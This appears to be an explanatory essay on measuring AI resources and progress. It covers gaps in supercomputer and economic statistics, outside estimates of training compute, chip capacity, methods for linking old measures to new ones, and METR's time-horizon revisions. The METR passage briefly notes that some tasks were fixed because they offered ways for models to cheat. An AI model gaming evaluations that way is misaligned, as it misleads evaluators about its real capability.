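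To study AI supercomputers, researchers had to build their own record. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) searched company announcements, news reports and existing lists, and compiled data on more than 700 systems. They estimated that El Capitan, a US government machine that then led the TOP500, had 22 percent of the performance of Colossus, which the AI company xAI had built. This estimate compares the chips' advertised speeds in the less precise arithmetic that AI training uses, so it doesn't show where Colossus would rank on Linpack. They also found that companies' share of AI supercomputer performance had risen from under 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025. The TOP500 could not have shown this change because most of those companies don't take part in it.

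The substitute also has large gaps. Pilz and colleagues think their data cover only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. The data include 43 percent of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's, and government machines are probably easier to find than private ones. The TOP500 is also one of their main sources, so their data get worse when owners stop submitting to it. For example, China's share in their data reached about 40 percent at the start of 2022 and later fell to around 15 percent, and Pilz and colleagues can't tell whether that peak was real.

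Others have changed how they read the original list. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) looks only at the machines that are new to each edition, to see what people are buying now. This sensibly avoids the problem of old machines staying on the list, but the results still depend on who submits. The November 2026 edition had 27 new machines, the fewest ever, according to TOP500 (2026). Fewer organisations may be buying supercomputers, or fewer buyers may be reporting them.

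### Officials interfere: Argentina's consumer prices

In early 2007, with inflation rising, Argentina's government removed the official in charge of the monthly consumer price index at INDEC, the national statistics institute, and took control of how the institute calculated it. Part of the public debt rose with the index, so a lower figure saved the government money. Users had no formal warning, but the removal of senior staff was public, and the official index soon diverged from the indexes that some provinces compiled themselves.

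For most of the following years, Argentina's official annual inflation stayed near 10 percent while private economists put it at 20 percent or more. The economist Alberto Cavallo tested the official figure by collecting prices from supermarket websites between October 2007 and March 2011. In Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, his index roughly matched official inflation. In Argentina, it showed nearly three times the official rate. The match in the other four countries makes the result convincing, because a fault in the method should have appeared there too.

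In 2011 Argentina's government fined consultancies that published their own inflation estimates. Opposition members of Congress, who had parliamentary immunity, responded by publishing an average of the private figures every month. *The Economist* stopped printing the official index in 2012 and used one based on online prices instead. In 2013 the International Monetary Fund formally censured Argentina over the quality of its data.

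Argentina's new government took office in December 2015 and suspended the consumer price index, and INDEC, the national statistics agency, launched a new one in June 2016. INDEC advises users to treat its figures from January 2007 to December 2015 with caution, effectively declaring a nine-year break in the series. Economists who need a continuous series usually fill those years with provincial or private indices. These show the broad path of inflation, but they cover different places and products, and INDEC has no prices of its own from the period that would resolve the differences between them.

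### Collection stops for a while: US consumer prices in October 2025

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) collects prices and rents each month for its consumer price index. Most of that work stopped from 1 October to 12 November 2025 because Congress had not agreed on funding. The bureau had already collected the September prices, so it could publish them late. On 24 October the White House warned that the October figure would probably not appear, which it called a first in the country's history (Treasury & Risk, 2025). The BLS cancelled the October report on 21 November and published the November index on 18 December, after the Federal Reserve's last meeting of the year (Bloomberg, *BLS Axes October CPI Report, Sets Dec. 18 for November Data*, 2025).

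The BLS later collected most of the October data that was still available from sources other than surveys. It did not try to reconstruct the rest because it doesn't ask survey respondents to remember past prices, and its staff couldn't have collected two months of data in two weeks.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index* explains how the bureau filled in October prices so that it could compare them with November's. When a price is missing, the bureau usually estimates it from similar items whose prices staff collected that month. There were no such prices in October, so the bureau repeated the most recent known price, which is its last resort. That was the September price for most goods but the April figure for rents, because the bureau visits each group of rented homes only once every six months.

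This made October's rent increase zero, and the error lasted for months. If rents were rising by 3 percent a year, or about 0.25 percent a month, the index would miss the October rise and stay about 0.25 percent too low through the winter. In April 2026 the BLS returned to the same homes. It measured twelve months of rent increases but treated them as six months' worth, so in this example the monthly rise would come out at 0.49 percent, about twice the true rate. That corrected the level, but a yearly comparison starting from that winter's low figures will overstate rent inflation by about a quarter of a percentage point.

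Economists could have suggested better guesses, such as continuing the earlier trend in rents. The BLS refused to introduce one at short notice because people might have seen it as manipulating the data, an understandable fear given Argentina's experience. Its computer systems could also only run the existing method, and a change would have required public consultation. The bureau accepted a known error that anyone could correct for, even though an improvised estimate might have been closer to the truth.

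The bureau handled the same gap differently for other purposes. Its published tables show a dash for October, with a footnote about the funding lapse, and the 2025 average for most items uses 11 months instead of 12. Seasonal adjustment, which removes regular yearly patterns, required a value for October, so the bureau used the geometric mean of the September and November figures but did not present these estimates as observations.

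Interviewers also couldn't collect household spending data in October and November. This may affect the index for longer, because the BLS uses these data to decide how much weight each kind of purchase gets. It held expert panels on the problem in May 2026.

### Support is withdrawn: NOAA's billion-dollar disasters

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) kept a database of weather and climate disasters that each caused at least $1 billion of damage, adjusted for inflation. It covered 403 events from 1980 to 2024, which together cost more than $2.9 trillion. NOAA staff estimated each event's cost by combining insurance claims, government payments and other records, some of which were not public.

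On 8 May 2025 NOAA announced that it would stop updating the database, citing changed priorities, its legal mandates and staffing. The decision took effect at once, so 2024 was the last complete year. Cuts to the agency's staff earlier that year had been the main warning sign. NOAA left the existing data online, but users had no official count for 2025.

Climate Central, a nonprofit research group, hired Adam Smith, the scientist who had run the database at NOAA. In October 2025 it relaunched the series using the same method, and counted 14 disasters costing about $101 billion in the first half of that year. The gap lasted only five months because the old data were public and Smith, who knew how to produce new values, was willing to continue. Someone working only from the published totals would have had to guess at many of the judgements behind them. The new series depends on donations and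 on access to private insurance data.

### How far the cases apply to AI

For each case, the table gives the earliest sign that an outsider could have noticed.

| Failure | Case | Early sign | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The producer stops | M3, 2006 | The producer no longer used the measure in its own decisions | The full history survives, but users could rebuild only part of the measure |
| Respondents stop answering | UK Labour Force Survey, 2023 | Ten years of falling response | Substitute headline figures for over three months, then a repaired survey |
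| Suppliers stop submitting | TOP500, from about 2021 | No new entries, and papers describing unlisted machines | The list continues with gaps that nobody has filled |
| Officials interfere | Argentina's consumer prices, 2007 | Removal of senior staff, and a split from provincial indices | Nine years of unreliable figures, then a new index |
| Collection is interrupted | US consumer prices, October 2025 | A failure to agree on funding | One month permanently missing, with temporary errors in later months |
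| Support is withdrawn | NOAA's disaster database, 2025 | Staff cuts | A nonprofit resumed the series within months |

AI measures are most like the TOP500, because a few powerful owners choose whether to take part and the largest systems can be absent. Most repairs to the other series relied on something AI measures lack.

The first difference is the number of respondents. When a household doesn't answer the Labour Force Survey, the ONS can give more weight to similar households that do. The BLS similarly estimates a missing price from comparable prices when it has them. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so no similar company can stand in for OpenAI or Google.

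Developers also have little legal duty to supply data. Households can refuse the Labour Force Survey too, but the ONS could use payroll records instead because UK law requires employers to send them to the tax authority. A regulator also examined the substitute within weeks. A researcher who loses a developer's compute figure has no equivalent records, and no regulator reviews the developer's decision to withhold it. The Fed's 19 weeks of notice would be unusual for an AI company, which can leave a number out of its next report without warning.

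One advantage of AI measures is that developers can still publish withheld figures later, whereas prices not collected in October 2025 cannot be recovered. The owners of the missing Chinese supercomputers could also supply their results if they ran the test or still have the machines.

The hardest difference is that quantities in AI change meaning quickly. A month's rent meant the same thing in September and November, so the BLS could reasonably place October between them. In AI, a one-year gap can span several generations of models and a change in how developers train them. Pilz and colleagues describe training moving from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic and then partly to 8-bit, while developers usually don't report which they use. Operation counts from 2019 and 2025 may therefore cover different kinds of work even when both are accurate.

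The TOP500 is a carefully defined measure that has drifted far from what people want to know. On a separate test that allows less precise arithmetic, LineShine came fourth with 7.92 exaflop/s, less than half of El Capitan's 16.7. A machine owned by the Japanese company SoftBank ranked 21st on Linpack, the main list's test, and seventh on the less precise one. Submissions from every cloud company would make the main list complete, but it would still rank machines on arithmetic that AI developers seldom use.

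## Estimating training compute from outside

When a developer doesn't disclose a model's training compute, anyone who knows a few other facts about the model can calculate a rough value. By contrast, if a supercomputer's owner doesn't submit a Linpack score, nobody else can supply it. Researchers estimate training compute with two formulas, one based on the model and its data and the other on the chips used to train it.

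### The two formulas

The first formula, which implied about 83 billion parameters for AI21 Labs' 2024 model, applies to a dense transformer, the standard design of language model, in which every parameter helps to process every token:

> training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six in the formula is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Passing the token through the model takes two, one multiplication and one addition. Working back through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. The formula ignores attention, the step in which the model compares a token with earlier ones, but in a very large model this adds less than a tenth to the total.

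Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, the formula should use the number of active parameters, which can be a small fraction of the total. Using the total instead will make the estimate several times too high.

The second formula starts from the hardware:

> training compute ≈ chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

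Chip makers publish a chip's peak speed, which depends on the number format. Chips calculate faster with less precise numbers. Nvidia's H100, for example, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and twice as many in 8-bit. When a developer doesn't report the format, Epoch AI can often guess it from the model's age, since models from before 2019 typically used 32-bit numbers.

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. They lose time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Epoch AI puts the usual figure for large training runs at 30 to 50 percent. If a developer gives no figure, Epoch AI takes one from comparable models of about the same date. This is reasonable for a single model, but one wrong assumption can affect many entries in the database.

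### A check on Llama 3.1

Meta disclosed enough about Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from July 2024, to try both formulas. Its paper on the Llama 3 models gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens. The first formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same total Meta reports.

The model card gives 30.84 million hours on H100 chips, or 1.11 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds. At the 16-bit peak speed of 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the chips could have done 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations. Meta's total implies that they ran at about 35 percent of peak, well inside the usual range. Meta's paper reports 38 to 43 percent while training was under way. Stoppages probably explain the gap, because a chip waiting for a repair can still add to the hours.

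The agreement tests Meta's figures more than the second formula, because the 35 percent utilisation was calculated from the known training compute. Someone who had only the chip-hours would have had to assume a utilisation. Assuming 30 to 50 percent gives a range of 3.3 to 5.5 × 10²⁵, which contains the true value and is narrow enough to be useful. But if they had also wrongly assumed 8-bit arithmetic, every figure in that range would have doubled, and the range would no longer have contained the true value.

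### Estimates without parameters or chips

For most leading closed models, the developer publishes neither the number of parameters and training tokens nor the number of chips and training hours, so estimators have to infer them. Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong user who estimates the size of closed models, starts from the price a company charges for using a model and the profit it probably makes. The price and profit suggest how much compute each answer takes, and therefore how many active parameters the model has. Nesov then assumes that the developer divided its training compute efficiently between a larger model and more training text, which gives a number of tokens per parameter.

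Before December 2026, Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models had about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each one. That makes 78 trillion tokens, and the first formula gives 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The model's size enters this calculation twice, because the number of tokens is also calculated from it. If the guess at the size is too high by a factor of 1.5, the compute estimate will be too high by a factor of 2.25.

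Another method is to infer compute from benchmark scores. The estimator fits a line relating compute to score for models whose compute is known, then uses the line to estimate a new model's compute from its score. Suppose one model used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and scored 130 on a capability index, and another used 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and scored 140. Compute quadruples over ten points, so it doubles over five, and the estimate for a new model that scores 135 is 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

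This method assumes that the new model's developer is no better at turning compute into capability than the developers of the older models. If the developer has found a way to get the same score from half the compute, the model used 2 × 10²⁵, and the estimate is double the true figure. The method will usually overestimate compute, because the models with known compute tend to be older and training methods improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, comparing a new model with one a year older could overstate the new model's compute by a factor of six.

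An estimator can correct for this by dividing by an assumed rate of improvement, but then the assumption determines the result. Either way, the compute figure cannot be an independent check on capability. The model in the example will look exactly as efficient as average for its score, because the method put it on the line. Any estimate of algorithmic progress that used such values would be circular in the same way. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* avoids part of the problem by building its capability scale without using compute, but the compute figures also have to come from evidence other than capability scores.

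A database can record the method behind each estimate so that analysts can leave values inferred from benchmarks out of any comparison between compute and capability. Those values can stay in the database for readers who want a rough idea of a model's scale.

### How errors combine and what they do to a trend

Uncertainty in a product of several numbers is easiest to express as a factor. If an input is uncertain by a factor of 1.5, the true value probably lies between two-thirds of the estimate and one and a half times it. When the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the logarithm of the combined factor is the square root of the sum of the squared logarithms of the individual factors. The natural logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405, so three inputs each uncertain by a factor of 1.5 give 0.405 × √3 = 0.70, which corresponds to a combined factor of about 2. An estimate of 10²⁶ FLOP would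 then mean that the true value is probably between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

If all three inputs are off by a factor of 1.5 in the same direction, the estimate is off by a factor of 1.5³, or about 3.4. Nesov's estimate could have this problem because the number of tokens depends on the size of the model. The factor of 30 that Ritchie mentions for some published estimates implies much poorer information, since each of three independent inputs would have to be uncertain by a factor of about seven.

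These errors most affect estimates of recent growth. Suppose a developer's largest training run really grew from 2 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in two years, a 2.5-fold rise, or about 1.6 times a year. If outsiders knew the first value but estimated the second at 10²⁶, an error of a factor of 2 that is ordinary for this kind of estimate, they would calculate a fivefold rise, or about 2.2 times a year.

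An error in a single compute estimate has less effect on the measured growth rate over a longer period. If compute grew fivefold a year for six years and the last estimate was twice the true value, the measured growth would be 5.6-fold a year, still within Epoch AI's interval of four to six.

Having many models in the database reduces the effect of independent errors but not of shared ones. If estimators assume too high a utilisation or too many tokens per parameter for all recent models, the recent end of the curve will be too high. The points would still lie close to a line, so the trend would look convincing.

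### The test of December 2026

Developers rarely say how well outsiders have estimated their compute. In a post on 4 December 2026, Kaplan wrote that most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. backslashN quotes Kaplan as adding in the same post that many of the models used considerably less, and relays a clarification on Twitter that the 10²⁶ limit includes reinforcement learning.

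Anthropic had corrected an estimate downwards before. Willison (2025) posted a note in March from a writer whom the company had contacted about Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic said that it was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. That cost allows a rough estimate of its compute. At $2 per H100-hour, $30 million buys 15 million hours, about half of what Llama 3.1 used, which would be about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

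Anthropic's two corrections were in the same direction, which suggests a shared error in the outside estimates, at least for Claude models. They are weaker evidence about other developers. Anthropic also chose when to issue them, and a company has more reason to correct an estimate that puts its models above 10²⁶ operations, a threshold in some laws, than one that is too low.

Nesov responded to the news in the discussion under backslashN's post by cutting the estimate for the Opus 4 models. The new guess is 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives 27 trillion tokens and about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly a quarter of the old figure. The smaller model and the lower number of tokens per parameter each roughly halve the estimate. Nesov also now assumes lower utilisation and 16-bit instead of 8-bit arithmetic.

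Nesov's estimate of the hardware fell by less than the operation count, from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to 25,000, because the number format also changed. A chip takes about twice as long to do a 16-bit operation as an 8-bit one, so a quarter of the operations can still need half the chips. Compared with the new estimate, the old one was too high by a factor of 4 in FLOP but by a factor of 2 in the hardware Anthropic needed.

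The new figures fit under Anthropic's limit because Nesov chose them to fit. The limit shows that some input to the old estimate was too high, but not which one, and a different combination of changes would fit just as well. Estimators would learn much more from an exact figure for one older model, which they could use to test each assumption.

Epoch AI had not visibly revised its Claude estimates by then. The newest item in its *Data Insights* was from 3 December, the day before Kaplan's post, and its *AI scaling* gave 24 November as the model database's last update. A revision would need care, because Nesov thinks Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest models, are probably exceptions to Kaplan's limit. If so, lowering every Claude estimate would replace one shared error with another.

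The effect on the long-run trend depends on these exceptions. Fivefold yearly growth from Llama 3.1's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in July 2024 would reach about 9.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by July 2026. Most of Anthropic's models from that year used less than a ninth of that amount. The largest training runs may still be on the trend, since a company can release one very large model and several smaller ones. But compute for the largest run and for the typical leading model may now be growing at different rates, so a maintainer has to choose which series to publish.

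### What one total leaves out

Even an exact total for training compute would now describe a model less well than it did a few years ago. According to an essay by Epoch AI and contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, pretraining made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute when the EU was drafting its AI Act. More compute then meant training a larger model on more text, which fairly reliably made the model more capable. Developers have since added other ways of using compute, with very different returns.

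Reinforcement learning can produce large gains from little compute. OpenAI probably built o1 from GPT-4o, using less than a tenth of GPT-4o's training compute for the added reasoning training. The new model scored 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, against 48 percent for GPT-4o. Some of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer before it answered. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a cleaner case because researchers can follow one model through training. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 percent, and the reinforcement learning used only a fifth as much compute as pretraining.

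Compute for reasoning training was also growing about tenfold every three to five months when Epoch AI wrote the essay, while pretraining compute grew four to five times a year. Even at the slower end of that range, a stage that started at a tenth of pretraining would overtake it in about seven months. Developers don't publish the split, so outsiders can't tell when or whether this happened. The 6 × parameters × tokens formula covers only pretraining. To estimate the compute used for reinforcement learning, outsiders would need to know how many answers the model wrote during that stage and how long they were.

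Distillation raises a different problem, because some of the compute behind a model went into another one. A large "teacher" model helps to train a smaller "student", which learns to imitate the teacher's internal predictions. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the compute used to train the teacher. A full count would include training both models and generating the teacher's predictions, but most counts include only the student's training. Meta used distillation for the smaller Llama 4 models, and Nesov suspects that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 was partly distilled from Mythos 5. If so, a modest figure for Opus 4.8 would be accurate for its own training but would leave out much of the compute needed to produce it.

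Generating synthetic data, which is text written by another model, can also use a lot of compute. It took about a quarter of the pretraining compute budget for Microsoft's phi-4, though Epoch AI describes that as an extreme case. The EU's rules count this compute, but a US executive order that is no longer in force did not. Epoch AI's totals add pretraining and later training without weighting either, and leave out synthetic data, which lowers the total by up to a quarter for a model like phi-4. They also leave out compute used by the models that grade answers during reinforcement learning, although OpenAI's researchers gave such models some of the credit for their 2025 result at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

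A model's abilities also depend on things that happen after training. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's o3 with and without tools such as a code environment and finds that it scores much higher with them, although its training compute is the same in both cases.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan now considers compute an insufficient indicator of a model's capabilities. Epoch AI holds a similar view but still finds compute useful. Developers decide roughly how much to use before training begins, auditors can check the amount afterwards, and it is comparable between companies. The most capable models will also probably continue to come from those who spend the most, so compute can show which models deserve a closer look even if it can't rank them.

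These objections matter most to people who use compute to predict capability. People who track the resources that go into AI models can accept that the relationship between compute and capability is changing, and may even want to measure the change. Their difficulty is deciding what to count, because a total that includes reinforcement learning but omits teacher models and synthetic data covers a changing share of the resources used.

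A maintainer can keep estimates more comparable over time by recording compute for pretraining, later training, teacher models and synthetic data in separate columns, with blanks where nothing is known. Pretraining was at least 90 percent of older models' compute, so a single figure can start both a pretraining series and a total series with an error of no more than about a tenth, but recent models need a separate figure for each series.

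### Chips, data centres and accounts

Some measures of computing power describe the capacity of companies or of the whole world and don't depend on facts about individual models. They use evidence from companies' chip purchases, building construction and reports to investors.

Chip sales give the broadest view. Since chips differ in speed, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total computing speed. By this measure, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. Counting chips would give a lower rate. For example, between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, rose about 65 percent to roughly 800,000, while their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents because the newer chips were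 faster.

Trade data also show where AI chips go. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Sales and import data don't show how buyers use the chips.

Satellite images show when a particular data centre goes up and how much cooling equipment it has, and permits can list its generators or power supply. An analyst can use this information to estimate the site's electrical power, and then how many chips it could run. The chip estimate depends on the age of the chips. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI's reported power and estimated computing capacity at the end of each year imply that a gigawatt supported about 515,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 and about 917,000 in 2025. Over those two years OpenAI's power grew about 9.5 times and its computing capacity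 about 17 times, so tracking power alone would have missed almost half of the growth in capacity.

Power also doesn't show who is using a site. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. SpaceX rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, although its AI division competes with them. Epoch AI's explorer of chip users tries to assign capacity to the developer that uses it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts the capacity a developer uses for research, training and inference (running finished models). It excludes capacity that a parent company rents to others, so what Anthropic rents from Google doesn't count towards Google DeepMind. The table gives the estimates for December 2025.

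| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent interval | Top of interval ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 2.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 2.7 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 1.3 |

The intervals are widest for Google DeepMind and Meta because outsiders can't see how their parent companies divide capacity between AI research and other uses. OpenAI is the only one of the five to have disclosed its power capacity over several years. The explorer therefore still depends on some disclosure about the company rather than the model. If OpenAI stopped publishing its power figures, the estimate would probably become less certain.

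As a rough check on the totals, Epoch AI separately estimates that OpenAI had 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that the top five developers together probably had under half. The medians in the table add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, of which OpenAI has 1.7 million. If OpenAI's share is 10 to 15 percent of the world total, the five together have 35 to 53 percent. The two estimates agree, but both come from Epoch AI and probably share some evidence.

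Company accounts are useful because companies have legal reasons to get them right. Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, finds that Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against 433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has roughly tripled each year. At 2 dollars an hour, 10 billion dollars would pay for about 2.3 million H100s running all quarter. That is roughly twice the table's estimate for Anthropic, which is plausible for a company that was growing so fast. The result depends heavily on the assumed hourly price, and spending can also rise because chips become more expensive.

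The computing capacity that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic had at the end of 2025 could do 10²⁶ operations in about three days at 35 percent utilisation. Total capacity therefore puts almost no useful limit on the compute used to train any one Claude model. Most of a developer's computing power goes to other things, including running its products and doing experiments that never lead to a released model.

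A few companies have disclosed enough to estimate what share of their research compute spending goes to final training runs. Epoch AI puts the share at 22.6 percent for MiniMax and 12.3 percent for Z.ai, two Chinese developers that described their research spending in documents for their Hong Kong share listings. For OpenAI in 2024, it was 9.6 percent of about $5 billion, or $480 million. MiniMax's share is more than twice OpenAI's, so multiplying another developer's research budget by a typical share gives only a very rough estimate of its spending on final training runs. That estimate also covers all of the developer's released models together and is in dollars rather than FLOP.

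### When the unit changes

Measures of capacity are vulnerable to changes of unit too. Peak FLOP per second is a reasonable guide to how fast chips can pretrain a model, but a poorer guide to inference, because a model generates its answer one token at a time and the chip spends much of that time moving data from memory. Bogaart and colleagues note that inference can improve much more than peak FLOP per second suggests. Epoch AI has introduced an Inference Performance Index to capture these improvements.

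The choice of unit greatly affects measured growth. Epoch AI combined the index with chip sales to estimate the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which a model carries out a long task in many steps. That capacity grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6 times, so the same computing power could do nearly 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. If a maintainer switched a curve from 8-bit operations to agentic capacity partway through, the chart would show a sudden acceleration even though the chips were the same.

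A count of H100-equivalents can change in the same way, because it depends on the number format used for the comparison. An H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic, while Nesov puts the ratio for Rubin, Nvidia's newer design, at 4.4. A Rubin chip therefore counts for 2.2 times as many H100s in an 8-bit comparison as in a 16-bit one. As companies install more Rubin chips, the 8-bit and 16-bit totals will move further apart, and a series that doesn't state its number format will become hard to interpret.

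For most purposes it is safest to keep publishing the old unit beside the new one, and to store the number and type of chips so that later users can redo the conversion. Inference capacity may also become more relevant to training. In reinforcement learning a model has to generate many answers to learn from, so some of the hardware gains that the new index measures probably also speed up training.

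## Linking an old measure to its replacement

When a compiler publishes an old unit beside a new one for a while, some cases or periods have a value in both. Linking uses this overlap to put the two on one scale. The simplest method is to measure some cases both ways, divide the new values by the old ones, and multiply the rest of the old series by that ratio.

In an invented example, the old method gives 100, 200 and 400 for three successive years, and the new method gives 520 for the third. Dividing 520 by 400 gives a ratio of 1.3. Multiplying the first two values by this ratio gives 130 and 260, so the linked series still doubles every year. Calculating the ratio requires measuring the third year with both methods.

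The calculation assumes that the ratio between the old and new measures also holds for cases that nobody measured both ways. The ratio may vary with the size of the value, the type of case or the date, and this may not be apparent if only a few cases were measured both ways.

### Two official links

In 1999 the United States began classifying causes of death under the tenth revision of the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases (ICD-10) instead of the ninth (ICD-9). To link the two, the US National Center for Health Statistics coded a large sample of 1996 death certificates under both revisions. For each cause, it divided the number of deaths under ICD-10 by the number under ICD-9 and published the result as a "comparability ratio".

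The table applies three of the ratios to deaths in 1998, the last year of ICD-9.

| Cause of death | Ratio | 1998, ICD-9 | 1998, converted | 1999, ICD-10 | Change without linking | Change with linking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza and pneumonia | 0.698 | 91,871 | 64,144 | 63,730 | −31% | −1% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 1.554 | 22,725 | 35,306 | 44,536 | +96% | +26% |
| Heart disease | 0.986 | 724,859 | 714,566 | 725,192 | 0% | +1% |

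ICD-10 more often treats pneumonia as a consequence of another illness and counts the death under that illness, so without the ratios, pneumonia deaths would appear to have fallen by almost a third in one year. For Alzheimer's disease, linking removes most of the apparent rise but leaves a real increase of about a quarter. Each cause needs its own ratio, because an average over all causes would be close to 1 and would correct almost nothing.

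The switch from LIBOR to its replacements used a difference instead of a ratio to link the old and new rates. LIBOR was an estimate of the interest rate at which large banks could borrow from each other, and lenders used it to set the interest on many loans. In dollar contracts its main replacement was SOFR, the rate for overnight loans secured on US government bonds. LIBOR was usually higher because it covered longer loans and included the risk that a bank might fail. A ratio would have worked badly because interest rates can fall almost to zero, where a tiny change in the rate changes the ratio sharply.

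ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade association, decided in advance that the spread added to SOFR would be the median difference between LIBOR and SOFR over the five years before regulators announced LIBOR's end. The announcement came on 5 March 2021 and fixed the dollar spreads at 0.11448 percentage points for one-month LIBOR, 0.26161 for three-month and 0.42826 for six-month. A borrower with a $10 million loan tied to three-month LIBOR would have paid about $26,000 a year less if the lender had switched to SOFR without the spread.

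A fixed spread reproduces the usual gap between the rates but not its movements. In March 2020, the gap between three-month LIBOR and SOFR widened to well over one percentage point as lenders worried about banks. SOFR plus 0.26161 percentage points would not have shown that change. The link therefore works for setting a fair payment on a loan, but not for detecting stress among banks, as economists had used LIBOR to do.

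### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR has revised its time horizons several times since 2025 and has published enough detail to trace the effect of each revision. The calculation begins with a set of tasks and an estimate of how long each takes a human expert. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If nobody has succeeded or tried, a researcher estimates the time. An AI model then attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or failure.

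As METR explains in a note on its modelling, it then fits a curve to each model's results. The curve can be written as:

> probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50 percent chance of success. A model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 1 has an 80 percent chance on a 15-minute task and a 20 percent chance on a four-hour task. With a β of 0.5, the curve is flatter, and the model reaches 80 percent only on tasks of under four minutes.

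METR also publishes the 80 percent horizon, which depends on β as well as *h*. It is therefore more sensitive than the 50 percent horizon to small changes in the fit, as the example shows.

The result is a kind of link, because it converts success rates on a particular set of tasks into minutes of human work. A new set of tasks can change the conversion even if the models stay the same.

### From version 1 to version 1.1

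In January 2026 METR released version 1.1 of its time horizons. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, raising the total from 170 to 228, and revised another 53 because they had confusing instructions, scoring errors, or ways for models to cheat. The number of tasks that take a human at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR also replaced Vivaria, its own software for running the tests, with Inspect, an open-source program from the UK AI Security Institute.

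METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. It did not re-estimate the rest, in some cases because the models were no longer available. The table gives horizons in minutes for seven models that have a published value in both versions.

| Model | Version 1 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
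| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

No single ratio can link these two versions, because the new one lowered the estimated horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones. This made progress look faster. For models since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, so horizons grew by a factor of about 6.9 a year instead of 4.6. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and so measure a slightly different quantity, but it considers the new set better and accepts the change.

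The new estimates mostly fall within the old confidence intervals, but this is less reassuring than it sounds. METR calculates the intervals by randomly resampling tasks and attempts, so they show how much a result might change with an entirely new set of tasks. Version 1.1 kept 155 of the original 170 tasks, so its estimates should differ from the old ones by much less than that.

Over the full trend since 2019, the doubling time stayed at 196 days. However, METR didn't retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, because they would have needed large changes to the software that lets models use tools. It joined their old values to the new values for later models and calls the result a stitched trend. None of the three has both an old and a new value, so nobody knows whether their values would also have fallen, as GPT-4's did.

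The stitched figure is still fairly reliable because, as with the compute trend, an error at one end matters less over a long period. Horizons doubled about 12.6 times between GPT-2 in February 2019 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, or once every 196 days. If retesting had halved the oldest values, there would have been about one more doubling, and the doubling time would have fallen by only 7 percent, to roughly 182 days.

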